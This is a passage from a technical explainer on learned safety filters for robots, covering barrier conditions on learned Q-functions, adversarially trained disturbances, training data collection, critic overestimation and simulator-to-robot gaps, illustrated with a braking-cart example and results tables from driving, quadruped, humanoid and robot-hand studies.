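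An ordinary barrier filter needs the dynamics f to compute h at the next state. With V as the barrier function, its condition would be V(f(x, u)) ≥ βV(x). In the safe set, this is equivalent to Q(x, u) ≥ βV(x), which the filter can check by evaluating a network at the present state. The equivalence holds because the margin equation defines Q(x, u) as the smaller of g(x) and V at the next state. In the safe set, g(x) is never below V(x), and so never below βV(x), which means Q(x, u) reaches βV(x) exactly when V at the next state does. The network learned from recorded next states, so its scores already include the effect of the dynamics.

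An exact V also makes it unnecessary to search for a valid barrier function. The best action scores V(x), which is at least βV(x) when V(x) is not negative, so every safe state has an acceptable action. Outside the safe set, no action meets the condition. If V is −0.2 and β is 0.7, an action would have to score at least −0.14, but the best one scores −0.2. *Safety with Agency* overlooks this case in its proof and states that an acceptable action exists everywhere. In practice, the filter can send the fallback action when no action qualifies.

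Finding the nearest acceptable action requires a search. Oh and colleagues test 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the task action and the fallback action and take the acceptable one closest to the task action. At 30 decisions a second, the filter must run the critic 60,000 times a second, which a graphics processor can do in batches. A filter can instead start at the task action and take small steps in the direction that raises Q fastest, but this can stall where the learned Q is flat.

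Searching only along the line excludes most actions. In a car, it ties steering, throttle and brake together, so a driver who only needs to brake harder also gets some of the fallback policy's steering. But when the team searched the whole action space, safety was unsatisfactory. A likely reason is that a wider search has more chances to find an action that the critic wrongly scores as safe. Candidates on the line, by contrast, lead towards an action that a second network has learned to treat as the safest.

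### Eighty-three drivers

Oh and colleagues tested both rules with people as the task policy. The participants drove a simulated BMW around the Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, and tried to overtake a slower car. The simulator, Assetto Corsa, does not expose its equations of motion. Of the 83 participants, 29 drove with the barrier filter, 29 with a switching filter and 25 with neither. Both filters used the same critic, so only the run-time rule differed. Each person drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with the assigned filter, if any, and five more without. Before the middle session, the team told everyone only that they might receive assistance.

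The barrier filter brought failures close to zero. It significantly reduced failures and departures from the track compared with unassisted driving, but not compared with the switching filter. The difference in collisions was not significant, and the team suggests this is because some unassisted drivers left the track before they could collide.

The filters differed more clearly in how they intervened. The barrier filter changed the driver's input 30% of the time and the switching filter 20%, but the barrier filter's changes were smaller on average, at 0.18 against 0.31. The size of a change is the length of the difference between the driver's input and the final input, with each control running from −1 to 1. Drivers with the barrier filter also felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied than those with the switching filter. The barrier filter's ratings for control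 and smoothness did not differ significantly from those given by unassisted drivers.

Drivers with the switching filter rated it less predictable than unassisted drivers rated their supposed assistant. This is weak evidence, because answers to the two predictability questions hardly agreed with each other. Participants also felt no real motion, so the smoothness ratings reflect what they saw and what their hands and feet did. In the last session, both groups that had driven with a filter were slower on average than before, while the unassisted group kept improving. The differences were not significant, but they are consistent with the team's concern that drivers come to rely on the filter.

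The team chose β = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They later replaced the drivers with a trained racing policy and tested ten values of β from 0 to 0.9. Higher values made the drive smoother but changed the policy's input more on average. With β = 0, the filter steps in only when the task action would score below zero, as a switching filter does, but it sends the mildest acceptable correction instead of the fallback action.

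### Adding the worst disturbance

The critic in the driving study did not allow for wind, pushes or errors in the simulator. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a disturbance d to the Q-function and required

min Q(x, u, d) ≥ βV(x),

where the minimum runs over all disturbances within a fixed limit. An action now has to keep enough safety value under the worst of them.

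Searching for the worst disturbance separately for every candidate action takes too long on a complex robot, so the team trained a network that takes the state and a candidate action and returns a harmful disturbance. They first trained it against the fallback policy, which acted to keep the robot safe. Candidate actions can include ones that the fallback policy would never choose, so the team then trained the network further against many earlier versions of the controller. At run time, each candidate action needs one pass through this network and one through the critic.

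The main test used a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 36 state variables and 12 joint commands. The task policy walked the robot to the right while the disturbance network pushed its torso with up to 50 N, choosing the direction and the point of contact. A run failed if any monitored corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. Over 50 trials per method, the robot stayed safe in 16% of trials without a filter, 38% with the switching filter and 100% with the barrier condition. The switching filter also switched between its two policies so often that the robot made little progress.

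Oh and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the critic, which do more harm when the filter intervenes only at the last moment. Their switching rule used a threshold of zero, and a higher one might have narrowed the gap. The test also favoured the barrier filter because the network that pushed the robot was the same one that this filter used to predict the push. A differently trained adversary might have applied forces that the filter did not predict. The theoretical result for the trained filter covers only disturbance networks whose parameters are close to those of the learned one. Even under the tested forces, 50 safe runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

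### Solving for the action with learned slopes

A search is unnecessary if the barrier condition is linear in the action. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, assume that each motor command affects the rate of change of the state in proportion to its size, although the proportion may vary from state to state. Forces and torques usually act this way. The rate at which V changes is then also linear in the action, so two networks are enough to describe it. One learns V(x). The other learns a list of slopes a(x), which give the effect of each command on the rate of change, and a number b(x), the highest rate that any action can achieve. An action is acceptable if

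a(x)·u − max a(x)·u′ + b(x) + αV(x) ≥ 0.

The first two terms measure how far the action falls short of the best one. The user chooses the constant α, which sets how fast V may fall. Finding the closest action under a linear condition is a quadratic program, a standard problem that solvers handle quickly and exactly. Unlike the search along a line, the quadratic program covers the whole action space.

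For the cart at 0.9 m and 2 m/s, the slope a is −1 per m/s² of acceleration. Full braking holds V constant, so b is 0, and with α = 5 the condition requires braking at 1.5 m/s² or more. For steps of 0.1 seconds, the barrier condition with β = 0.5 requires nearly the same braking. With α = 20, the condition allows the cart to coast, but one step later the cart can no longer stop in time. The condition controls the rate of change at a single instant, so the right α depends on the step length. In this example, α times the step length should not exceed 1.

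If even the best action would let V fall too fast, the quadratic program has no solution, and the filter sends the action that raises the estimated V the most. Kim and Kim tested the filter on four simulated systems, with a million decisions on each. This failure never happened on a double integrator or on single and double inverted pendulums, but it happened in 0.23% of decisions on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. At 100 decisions a second, that would be about once every four seconds. Hopper's foot strikes the ground, which breaks the assumption of smooth motion, but the filter still reduced failures while a task policy was learning to hop. A switching version of the filter performed worse in the same experiments.

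### Learning the correction itself

A network can also learn to output the corrected action directly. *FAITH* trains a filter network that receives the state and the task action u₀ and adds a correction to obtain the final action u. With the signs reversed so that high scores mean safety, the network minimizes

‖u − u₀‖² + k · max{0, m − Q(x, u)}.

The first term keeps the correction small. The second, weighted by k, penalizes actions whose score is below a safety margin m. The network initially makes almost no correction, and k rises during training. Training uses recorded states and a mix of recorded and random task actions. At run time, the filter needs only one pass through this network, without the critic or a search.

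Because safety enters as a penalty, the network breaks the condition if the penalty is too weak. Suppose the cart is at 0.9 m and moving at 2 m/s, the proposed action is to coast, and m is 0. With k = 10, braking at about 0.5 m/s² gives the smallest total, but the cart can't then stop in time. Once k reaches about 20, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² and the cart stays safe. *FAITH* reports a similarly sharp change on its own double integrator. Almost no runs were safe at a quarter of the usual k, 99.99% were safe at half, and all were safe at the full value.

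The same formula works when no safe action exists and the penalty applies to every action. A large k then pushes the network towards the action with the highest score, which keeps the worst failure smallest. The team proved that an ideal filter's action scores within D²/k of the best one, where D is the largest distance between two possible actions. For example, the cart at 1.2 m and 2 m/s is already certain to cross the limit. With k = 20, the filter would brake it at only 1 m/s², and full braking requires a k of about 42. A k just large enough to keep this cart safe can therefore be too small to brake it fully once it can no longer avoid crossing the limit.

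The team tested this on a simulated humanoid that had to stay out of a region representing a person while something pushed it. Falling did not count as a failure. The robot stayed out in 85% of runs with the filter, compared with 22% without it. After a hard push, the filtered robot gave up its balance and fell away from the person. In runs where every tested method entered the region, the filtered robot went in about 40% less far on average than the unfiltered one. This measures only distance, not the force of an impact.

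To compare the network with a search, the team replaced it with one that tests 1,025 sampled actions using the same critic. The search was 18 times slower. It performed about as well as the network on the double integrator, but in a simulated driving task it kept 97% of runs safe, compared with 100% for the network. This agrees with the poor safety that Oh and colleagues saw when they searched the whole action space for the racing car, although neither result shows exactly why a search does worse.

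ResSafe, the method behind Chuang and colleagues' survival-reward filter, also computes its correction in one pass. During training, a finished task policy proposes actions and stays fixed. The network therefore learns what that policy is likely to do next and which corrections compensate for its mistakes, whereas *FAITH* scores an action by what the safest later behaviour could achieve. ResSafe does not score the safety of actions, so a small correction could mean either that the state is safe or that the network has missed a danger.

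### Simulating the fallback before accepting an action

A filter can test the fallback policy in simulation instead of trusting a score. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced gameplay filters in 2024, and Oh and colleagues mention this kind of simulated check as one way to verify a learned filter at run time. In each control cycle, the filter works as follows:

1. It copies the robot's current state into a simulator that runs faster than real time.
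2. The simulated robot takes the task action for one step.
3. The fallback policy then takes over for a fixed number of steps, while a learned adversary disturbs the robot as harmfully as it can.
4. If the simulated robot never enters the failure set, the real robot takes the task action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback action.

In simulation, coasting from 0.9 m at 2 m/s takes the cart beyond the limit even though the fallback policy then brakes fully, so the filter rejects coasting. Braking at 1 m/s² passes the test if no disturbance acts on the cart.

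In this test, a mistake by the fallback policy makes the filter too cautious. If the policy brakes too gently, the simulated cart crosses the limit and the filter rejects an action that a better policy could have made safe. A critic that overestimates safety instead makes the filter too permissive. The simulated test is also too permissive if the model leaves out a wet floor, as with a barrier function, or if the simulated adversary is too weak. The filter cannot detect a crash that happens after the last simulated step, so the simulation should ideally continue until the robot reaches a state in which it can stay safe, such as a standstill.

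The method again requires a model at run time, although the model's equations need no special form. At 50 decisions a second, the filter has 20 milliseconds to simulate the roughly 50 steps needed to look one second ahead. The basic version still switches fully to the fallback policy, so its interventions can be as abrupt as those of a filter that uses a critic.

### A comparison on a simulated hand

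Chuang and colleagues covered three of these rules in the simulated rubber-duck test that compared their survival-reward filter with margin-based ones. They ran each setting in 1,024 parallel simulations, each with 50 goals. The critic for the switching and nearest-action filters predicts a range of possible safety values, and the filters use the average of the worst part of that range. Using a smaller part makes them more cautious. The nearest-action filter tests 16 candidate actions on the line between the task action and the fallback action.

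| Rule | Goals with a drop | Goals reached | Goals reached at the stricter tolerance | Mean time to first drop (s) | Average change to the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9.1% | 92.1% | 88.4% | 154 | – |
| Learned correction (ResSafe) | 4.5% | 91.3% | 80.1% | 266 | 15.3% |
| Nearest acceptable action, β = 0.95 | 4.8% | 82.0% | 70.8% | 230 | 17.2% |
| Switching | 8.2% | 79.3% | 71.3% | 154 | 16.5% |

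A goal counts as reached if the duck comes within 2 cm and 0.4 radians of its target. The stricter tolerance is 1 cm and 0.2 radians. A simulation without a drop is counted as 500 seconds when calculating the mean time to the first drop.

The three filters changed the actions by similar amounts on average, so their results differed mainly because of when and how they made the changes. Switching helped very little. Three of its five tested settings led to slightly more drops than no filter, though the differences were close to statistical noise. The most cautious setting reduced drops to 5.7%, but the hand reached only 61% of its goals. Perhaps the fallback policy often took over when the duck was already slipping, or the sudden change of action disturbed the grip.

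The nearest-action filter could prevent many more drops, but at its most cautious setting, where the hand dropped the duck in only 0.5% of attempts, the hand reached fewer than 10% of its goals. The filter's results depended strongly on β and on how pessimistic an estimate it took from the critic. The learned correction has only the weight w to tune, which the team set to 0.5 here.

The learned correction performs better partly because it does not need its critic at run time. The critic is used only during training, so it could take exact velocities and contact forces from the simulator as inputs, which gave the correction network a better training signal. The switching and nearest-action filters use their critic at every step, so it had to learn from the limited information that a real hand's sensors provide.

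Training the learned correction on a single task policy may also have helped. The comparison tested it only with that policy, so it does not show how the filter would perform with another. Chuang and colleagues need about four hours to train a filter for a new policy, compared with 28 to 30 hours for most of the task policies. The *FAITH* filter has passed a limited test of reuse, in which the team froze it and trained a new task policy whose actions passed through it. Every run in the simulated driving task stayed safe, and the average return was only 4% lower than when policy and filter had learned together. However, the new policy could adapt to the filter as it learned, which a finished policy or a scripted controller cannot do.

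## Gathering failures to learn from without breaking the robot

A filter's networks can only recognize a dangerous action if their training data show what such actions lead to, whatever rule the filter uses at run time. The data must include both failures and near-failures so that the critic can distinguish actions that narrowly avoid failure from those that cause it. Collecting each of these examples on a real robot may damage it enough to need repair.

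### Failing in simulation

A simulated fall uses computing time but doesn't damage a robot. Wu and colleagues trained the filter for their touchdown robots in 2,048 parallel simulations.

A simulated episode can also start anywhere, including in useful states that may be hard to reach by chance. The example cart is on the border of the safe set when it is 1 m from the origin and moving at 2 m/s. From rest at the origin, the quickest way there is ten steps of full acceleration in the same direction, which a policy that picks left or right at random does once in 1,024 attempts. A simulator can start the cart in that state. In its double-integrator test, *FAITH* draws the starting position and speed at random from a range that includes irrecoverable states, which made up 350 of the 4,096 test starts.

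The critic is trained in simulation, so the method relies on the real robot behaving like the simulated one. Researchers often vary the physics between episodes as a precaution. Srinivasan and colleagues, for example, varied the foot friction and the body and leg masses of a simulated four-legged robot. The real robot's friction and masses then only have to lie within the simulated ranges.

However, random variation teaches the critic about typical conditions, and a filter must also work in bad ones. Suppose half of the simulated carts brake at 2 m/s² and half at 1 m/s², and the critic cannot observe which kind it is scoring. From 0.4 m at 2 m/s, the first kind can stop 0.6 m before the limit, while the second overshoots it by 0.4 m. The learned score will lie between +0.6 and −0.4. It may well be above zero, in which case the filter would approve a state from which half of the carts cross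 the limit.

Random pushes have the same weakness. If a push of up to 0.5 m/s² acts on the cart while it brakes from 2 m/s, the worst case is a push that points outwards for the whole 1.3 seconds of braking. If the direction is chosen at random on every step, this happens about once in 8,000 attempts.

### An adversary that learns the worst disturbance

Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023), in *ISAACS*, replaced random pushes with a second learner that tries to make the robot fail. The critic learns the value of a game between the two:

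V(x) = min{ g(x), max min V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The maximum is over the robot's actions u and the minimum is over the disturbances d. The minimum is on the inside, so the adversary chooses d after the robot chooses u. A positive value means that the robot can avoid failure even when the adversary sees each action before responding.

Oh and colleagues used the current form of this training in their 2026 work on robust barrier functions. It repeats three steps:

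1. The controller and the adversary play episodes in a simulator, which records the state, both choices, the next state x′ and its margin.
2. The critic Q(x, u, d) moves towards (1 − γ) g(x′) + γ min{ g(x′), Q(x′, u′, d′) }, where u′ and d′ are the two players' choices in the next state.
3. The controller changes its network to raise Q, with a bonus for exploring, and the adversary changes its own to lower Q.

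The adversary learns faster than the controller so that it stays close to the best response to the current controller. If both learned at the same speed, they could keep adapting to each other without settling. *MAGICS* (2024) proves that this kind of training converges, but only to a local solution, so a very different pattern of pushes might still defeat the robot. Hsu and colleagues also had saved controllers and adversaries play each other and ranked them on a leaderboard, which makes it harder for a controller to do well just by countering the latest adversary.

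The adversary needs a limit, because an unlimited one could make any robot fail. The table shows how different limits affect the cart at 2 m/s, with the disturbance expressed as an acceleration.

| Strongest disturbance (m/s²) | Braking left in the worst case (m/s²) | Stopping distance (m) | Rightmost safe position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
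| 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.00 | −2.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | Never stops | None |

A cart at 0.9 m is safe without disturbances but irrecoverable if the filter must allow for disturbances of up to 0.5 m/s². With a limit of 2 m/s², no moving cart is safe. The engineer's choice of limit determines which conditions the filter covers and how much it restricts the robot. The filter is not trained for gusts above that limit.

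The kind of disturbance matters as well as its size. The pushes to the torso in Oh and colleagues' quadruped simulation can represent wind or a bump, but they represent a late sensor reading poorly. In Wu and colleagues' work, the adversary was the opposing robot, which was limited by what its own legs could do.

Researchers can check a learned filter against the exact answer when the problem is small. Oh and colleagues trained a filter for a pendulum that must stay within 60° of upright while a force up to a tenth as strong as its motor disturbs it. The learned safe set nearly matched the one that a standard solver computed on a grid. The team then started 20 runs near the edge of the learned set, applying the worst disturbance they could compute against that filter, and the pendulum stayed up in all of them.

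### Failures collected in advance

Another approach is to collect failures before the robot starts its real task. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest doing this in simulation, at low speed or with a person standing by. They did all their practice in simulation, with 50,000 steps for a navigation task, 500,000 for a four-legged robot and a million for a hand that turns a cube. At 500 steps per episode, the four-legged robot practised for at least 1,000 episodes.

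During practice, the robot favours actions whose predicted risk is just below the limit. The critic learns most about the border between safe and unsafe actions from these, while clearly safe actions mostly confirm what it has already learned.

The real task was then a harder version of the practice task. The walking robot had to move at 0.4 m/s instead of 0.3 m/s, and it fell in about 5% of episodes while learning, roughly a third of the rate without a critic. That would still mean about 50 falls in 1,000 episodes, which few owners of an expensive robot would accept.

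The safety proof for this method assumes that the practice data cover every state and action the robot meets later. A robot that walks faster than it ever did in practice can easily break this assumption. The proof also assumes that from any state that isn't a failure, the robot can take some action that avoids failure at the next step. A cart moving too fast to stop before its limit has no such action. The team made these assumptions only for the analysis, and the falls show that the experiments did not satisfy them.

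Thananjeyan and colleagues needed far less data because they caused failures on purpose. For navigation, they started the robot in various places and drove it at the nearest obstacle. They did the same with a real surgical robot arm and 3D-printed obstacles. For a simulated arm that had to lift a block without toplling its neighbours, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements once it was close. They trained the critic and the fallback policy on these recordings before the task policy took its first action.

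The block task used 20,000 recorded steps, but 1,000 were enough for good results, and performance dropped clearly only with fewer. The method did much worse without pre-training. Training the critic and fallback policy only on the recordings hurt performance much less, so most of the benefit came from the failures collected in advance.

This assumes that somebody can cause the relevant failures deliberately, with little effort or damage, and that the robot will later fail in similar ways. The recordings can also come from other tasks. But driving at an obstacle gives the critic many examples of approaching danger and few of escaping it. In most of the team's tasks, the fallback policy was already in control when a failure happened, which means that the critic had detected the danger but the fallback policy could not avert it. This may be because the recordings contained few escapes, or because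 the team's discount factors allowed only a short warning time.

### Keeping old failures and practising the rescue

Collecting failures once is not always enough, because a successful filter prevents the failures used to train it. The robot also fails less often as the task policy improves, so new data contain fewer and fewer dangerous steps. A network trained only on recent data can then lose its ability to recognize danger. *FAITH*'s large replay buffer reduces this risk by keeping old steps, but some of them would become misleading if the robot's hardware changed.

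The training data may also lack the actions that the fallback policy chooses. The critic's training target includes the score of the safest next action, as chosen by the fallback policy. If the robot never carries out that action, nothing corrects a score that is too high. The fallback policy favors actions with high scores, so it tends to choose ones that the critic overrates. The error then spreads to earlier states through the same target.

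*FAITH* closes this gap by letting the fallback policy control the robot during part of the training. The resulting data goes into the replay buffer, but the task policy does not learn from it. For the humanoid, the method also penalizes fallback actions that differ from those in the buffer, which keeps the fallback policy near actions with known outcomes.

The team tested these choices on the double integrator and on Car-Circle, a simulated driving task that rewards a car for circling inside two walls. In the tests without fallback runs, they used ordinary filtered runs of the task policy instead. The table gives averages, with standard deviations where they help interpret the result.

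| Training | Double integrator: safe runs | Double integrator: return | Car-Circle: safe runs | Car-Circle: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.20 ± 0.71 |
| No fallback runs | 83.87% ± 27.92 | −221.6 | 97.66% ± 3.41 | 18.17 ± 1.29 |
| Task policy trained without the filter | 97.52% ± 2.74 | −230.5 | 98.44% ± 2.07 | 8.96 ± 5.21 |

If the 83.87% is an average over three training runs, as in the main experiment, its large spread means that two filters stayed at almost 100% and the third fell to about 52%. The drop from 100% to 83.87% therefore doesn't describe a typical run, and fallback runs seem to protect against an occasional very bad filter. Someone who trains only one filter without them could easily get a good one and conclude that fallback runs are unnecessary.

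### Training the task policy through the filter

In the last row of the table, the task policy learned without the filter, which corrected its actions only afterwards. Its return in Car-Circle was less than half that of a policy that had learned with the filter. Safety also fell slightly, perhaps because the task policy kept proposing unsafe actions, which filled the buffer with data that made the filter harder to learn.

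Training through the filter means treating it as part of the environment, so the task policy is rewarded for whatever the robot does after any correction. Suppose the policy proposes coasting and the filter makes the cart brake. If braking is recorded as the action that earned the reward, the policy never learns what happens when it proposes coasting, and it may keep proposing it. Thananjeyan and colleagues store the proposed action for the task policy and the executed one for the critic. Without this relabelling, their robot rarely completed its task.

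Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, solve the problem by computing how a small change in the proposed action alters the executed one, and training the policy accordingly. They can do this because their filter is a formula based on a model of the robot, not a learned Q-function. When they instead assumed that the executed action always changes by the same amount as the proposed one, the success rate of a simulated four-legged robot in unfamiliar surroundings fell from 61.4% to 6.2%. With the correct calculation, the robot reached 90% success in training in 30.6% fewer steps than without a filter.

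Neither method penalizes the policy for triggering the filter, so the policy learns to avoid interventions only when they reduce its reward. Otherwise, it may keep relying on them.

### Why a perfect filter costs nothing

Oh and colleagues' theorem on filtered training compares two problems. The first is to find the policy with the highest return among all policies that never fail. In the second, the policy may propose any action u in state x, but a perfect filter φ passes on φ(x, u), which determines both the effect and the reward.

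The best achievable return is the same in both problems. The robot takes only safe actions in the filtered problem, so no policy there can beat the best safe one. The best safe policy also earns its full return there, because a perfect filter changes none of its actions. The theorem also shows that a policy close to the best filtered return is equally close to the best safe return when it runs with the same filter. Learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems also converge on the filtered one, and the robot never fails during training.

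The proof requires a perfect filter and a safe start to every training episode. It also requires that the safe set is not empty, that the reward is bounded, and that the filter, the robot's dynamics and the task reward stay fixed. A learned filter is never perfect, and it changes while it is being trained. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can change even within an episode, so the task policy must adapt to a changing filter. *FAITH* holds the filter fixed during each update of the task policy, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

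The double integrator illustrates the theorem under nearly ideal conditions. *FAITH* trained a task policy through a filter built from the exact formula for the safe set. The policy's return was −219.40, against −219.37 for the best possible controller. With the learned filter, the return was −220.64, so the combined errors of the filter and the policy lowered the return only slightly here.

Oh and colleagues tested two learned filters on a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. The car had to reach a goal between pillars in one task and drive fast along a circle inside a square wall in the other. One filter relied on the critic's value. The other accepted an action only if the car came to a stop when the fallback policy was simulated from there. Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter allowed no collisions. The critic-based filter allowed some, but two methods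 that trained without a filter had more.

Both filtered policies finished with returns at least as high as the unfiltered methods. On the circle, the policy with the simulated check learned faster and ended with a clearly higher return. This may be because driving fast near a wall often ends an unfiltered episode early, while the filtered car can keep practising. In the goal task, where the direct route is often clear, the filter helped little.

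### Adding the filter late

Wu and colleagues extended the theorem to games between two robots, showing that if both players use perfect filters, the strategies they settle on are also the best available among safe ones. The guarantee covers only opponents that also play safely. Their experiments are more informative about practice, because the team also added the same learned filter to the policies of four competing methods after training. In the table, an arrow leads from the result without the filter to the result with it.

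| How the policy was trained | Wins, symmetric game | Games without a violation, symmetric game | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation, attack and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at each failure | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Penalty for each failure | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
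| Budget for failures | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Penalty that adapts to a budget | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made play safer in seven of the eight cases. It hardly changed who won in the symmetric game, but three of the four policies won less often with it in the game of attack and defence. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the policies never having learned to work with the filter. The policy trained with the filter developed feints and sudden turns earlier in training, probably because the filter intervened whenever the robot came close to falling.

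The four policies had already learned to act cautiously, so adding the filter may have made them too conservative. Adding it to a policy trained only for the task would have been a cleaner comparison.

### One filter for several policies

These results favour training the policy with the filter in place, but the two need not learn at the same time. Oh and colleagues first train the filter without any task and then freeze it, as do Wu and colleagues. The same filter can then work with any number of task policies, as long as the robot's dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. Freezing the filter also comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumption that the filter does not change.

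A filter that learns alongside a task sees many examples of the states that the task visits. In the double integrator, *FAITH*'s learned border was close to the true one along the paths that the robot took, but this is little evidence of its accuracy in the rest of the state space. A filter trained without a task has to be accurate wherever any later policy might go, so it depends more heavily on varied starting states and a strong adversary.

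Engineers can reuse the filter with a new policy, but a policy that has learned to rely on the filter may be dangerous without it.

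## Errors in the learned Q-function and ways to check for them

The proofs that a filter keeps a robot safe assume the exact Q-function, but a trained network only approximates it. Besides discounting and wrong failure labels, errors also come from the network and its training data, the simulator and the sensors.

### Choosing the best of several noisy scores

Every Q-learning update uses the highest estimated score among the next actions. Even if the network's errors average zero over all actions, the action with the highest estimate tends to have a positive error, so its score tends to be too high. *COP-Q* (2026), which presents a Q-learning method for safe robot control, describes this overestimation as a central challenge.

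The example cart at 1.2 m and 2 m/s can no longer stop before its 2 m limit, so its true value is −0.20. The table compares the true margin-based scores with those from two imaginary critics. Each critic's five errors add up to zero.

| Action for the next 0.1 s | True score | Critic A | Critic B | Lower of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
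| Coast | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| Accelerate at 1 m/s² | −0.51 | −0.81 | −0.16 | −0.81 |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | −0.62 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Highest score | −0.20 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.35 |

Critic A gives the state a value of +0.05, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the cart coast. The next update also passes this value back to earlier states. The margin equation caps each value at the current margin, but that margin is 0.8 here, well above 0.05, so the cap does not correct the error.

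The bias grows with the number of actions. If every action's true score is −0.2 and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimated score averages −0.09 with two actions, +0.03 with five and +0.11 with ten. With continuous actions, a fallback network that picks high-scoring actions has the same effect.

A common remedy is to train several critics from different random starting weights and use the lowest score for each action. In the table, this gives the state a value of −0.35 and selects full braking. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest prediction instead, because its critics predict cost. It calls this a heuristic because even the highest prediction may be too low. Adding critics also makes the filter more cautious. With the same errors, the lowest of five scores for a safe action with a true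 value of +0.1 averages −0.13, so the filter would usually reject it.

Averaging only the worst predictions is less extreme than using the single lowest one. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, using several networks that each predict the probability of avoiding failure for the next H steps. If eight of ten networks predict 0.95 and the other two predict 0.6 and 0.4, the mean is 0.86, the lowest prediction is 0.4, and the average of the worst fifth is 0.5. A single network that predicts a range of outcomes allows the same calculation, as in Chuang and colleagues' margin-based filters.

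### Unfamiliar states and actions

A network returns a score for any input, including states and actions unlike those in its training data. Scores for these unfamiliar inputs can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum over actions again favours the high ones. Disagreement between networks can reveal unfamiliar inputs, as in Seo and colleagues' UNISafe.

Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a simulated four-legged robot on flat ground, then tested them on uneven ground with stronger pushes. The networks disagreed more in unfamiliar situations, and the pessimistic estimate dropped before the robot fell. The robot completed more runs with the filter than with an ordinary policy or one with a neural barrier function. Networks that looked 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. Those that looked 50 steps ahead were harder to train and could become so cautious in new conditions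 that the robot succeeded less often.

Their filter responds to disagreement in a second way, which partly works against the first. It changes the action in the direction that raises the safety score fastest, and divides the size of the change by

‖a‖² + σ²/λ.

Here a is the slope of the score with respect to the action, σ is the disagreement between the networks and λ is a constant. If ‖a‖², σ and λ are all 1, the correction is half as large as it would be without disagreement. In an unfamiliar state, the filter lowers its safety estimate but also corrects the action less for a given shortfall. The smaller correction makes some sense because the networks may also be wrong about which direction is safer, but it leaves the robot closer to the task policy's action.

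Random outcomes can make a familiar situation look unfamiliar. For example, a ball may bounce unpredictably even if the network was trained on thousands of bounces. Each network in UNISafe therefore predicts both the next state and how much that state is likely to vary. The filter treats only disagreement between the networks as a sign of danger, so it does not avoid familiar situations just because their outcomes are random.

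### Differences between the simulator and the robot

A Q-function that is exact for the simulated cart can still be wrong for the real one, and the same is true of a hand-written barrier function. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, the filter approves states from which the cart cannot stop in time, and if they are stronger, the filter is too cautious.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They trained networks in simulation to predict failure, then applied them to recordings in which people pushed the robot or threw balls at it. The table shows the share of states leading to failure that each network wrongly rated as safe.

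| Training method | Balance, simulated | Balance, real | Thrown balls, simulated | Thrown balls, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.99 | 0.2% | 20.3% | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| λ-Reachability, λ = 0.5 | 31.9% | 18.8% | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| Discounted one-step equation | 49.3% | 45.2% | 60.5% | 72.2% |
| Direct training on complete runs | 0.1% | 19.9% | 2.1% | 23.2% |

The networks in the last row had almost perfect training signals and made few mistakes in simulation, yet they missed a fifth or more of the dangerous states on the real robot. A better learning rule alone would not have closed this gap. Some of it may be because the real pushes and throws produced a different mix of states than in simulation. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy joint sensors made the long look-ahead less useful for balance, whereas a motion-capture system tracked the balls along smooth, predictable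 paths.

One remedy is to compute the score for the worst of several plausible models. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) proves that such a score never overestimates safety under any of the models considered, whereas a score based on a single model can. The proof assumes that the encoder, which turns sensor data into a state, adds no errors, and it does not cover a robot whose behaviour falls outside the range of those models.

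The range can also change during operation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the model's predictions with what the robot then observes. It uses the recent errors to set a region around the next predicted state and searches that region for the lowest safety value. The filter stays permissive while the predictions are accurate and becomes stricter as they worsen. It can only react to errors that have already appeared, so if a cart reaches a wet patch at full speed, the filter may respond too late.

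### Late and missing sensor readings

When a robot is moving towards danger, a delayed reading makes it look safer than it is. At 2 m/s, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old places the cart 0.2 m behind its true position. When the cart is already at 1.1 m and can't stop in time, the filter uses a position of 0.9 m, where the cart could still stop. When the cart moves away from the limit, the same delay makes it look less safe than it is.

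Chuang and colleagues measured the delays of their robot hand by playing the same joint movements on the real hand and in simulation, then finding the time shifts that best aligned the two. They added these delays to the simulator, along with random variations and dropped commands, so the networks learned to act on old information. One could also handle a constant delay by predicting the present state from the last reading and the commands sent since, but this needs a model of the robot's dynamics.

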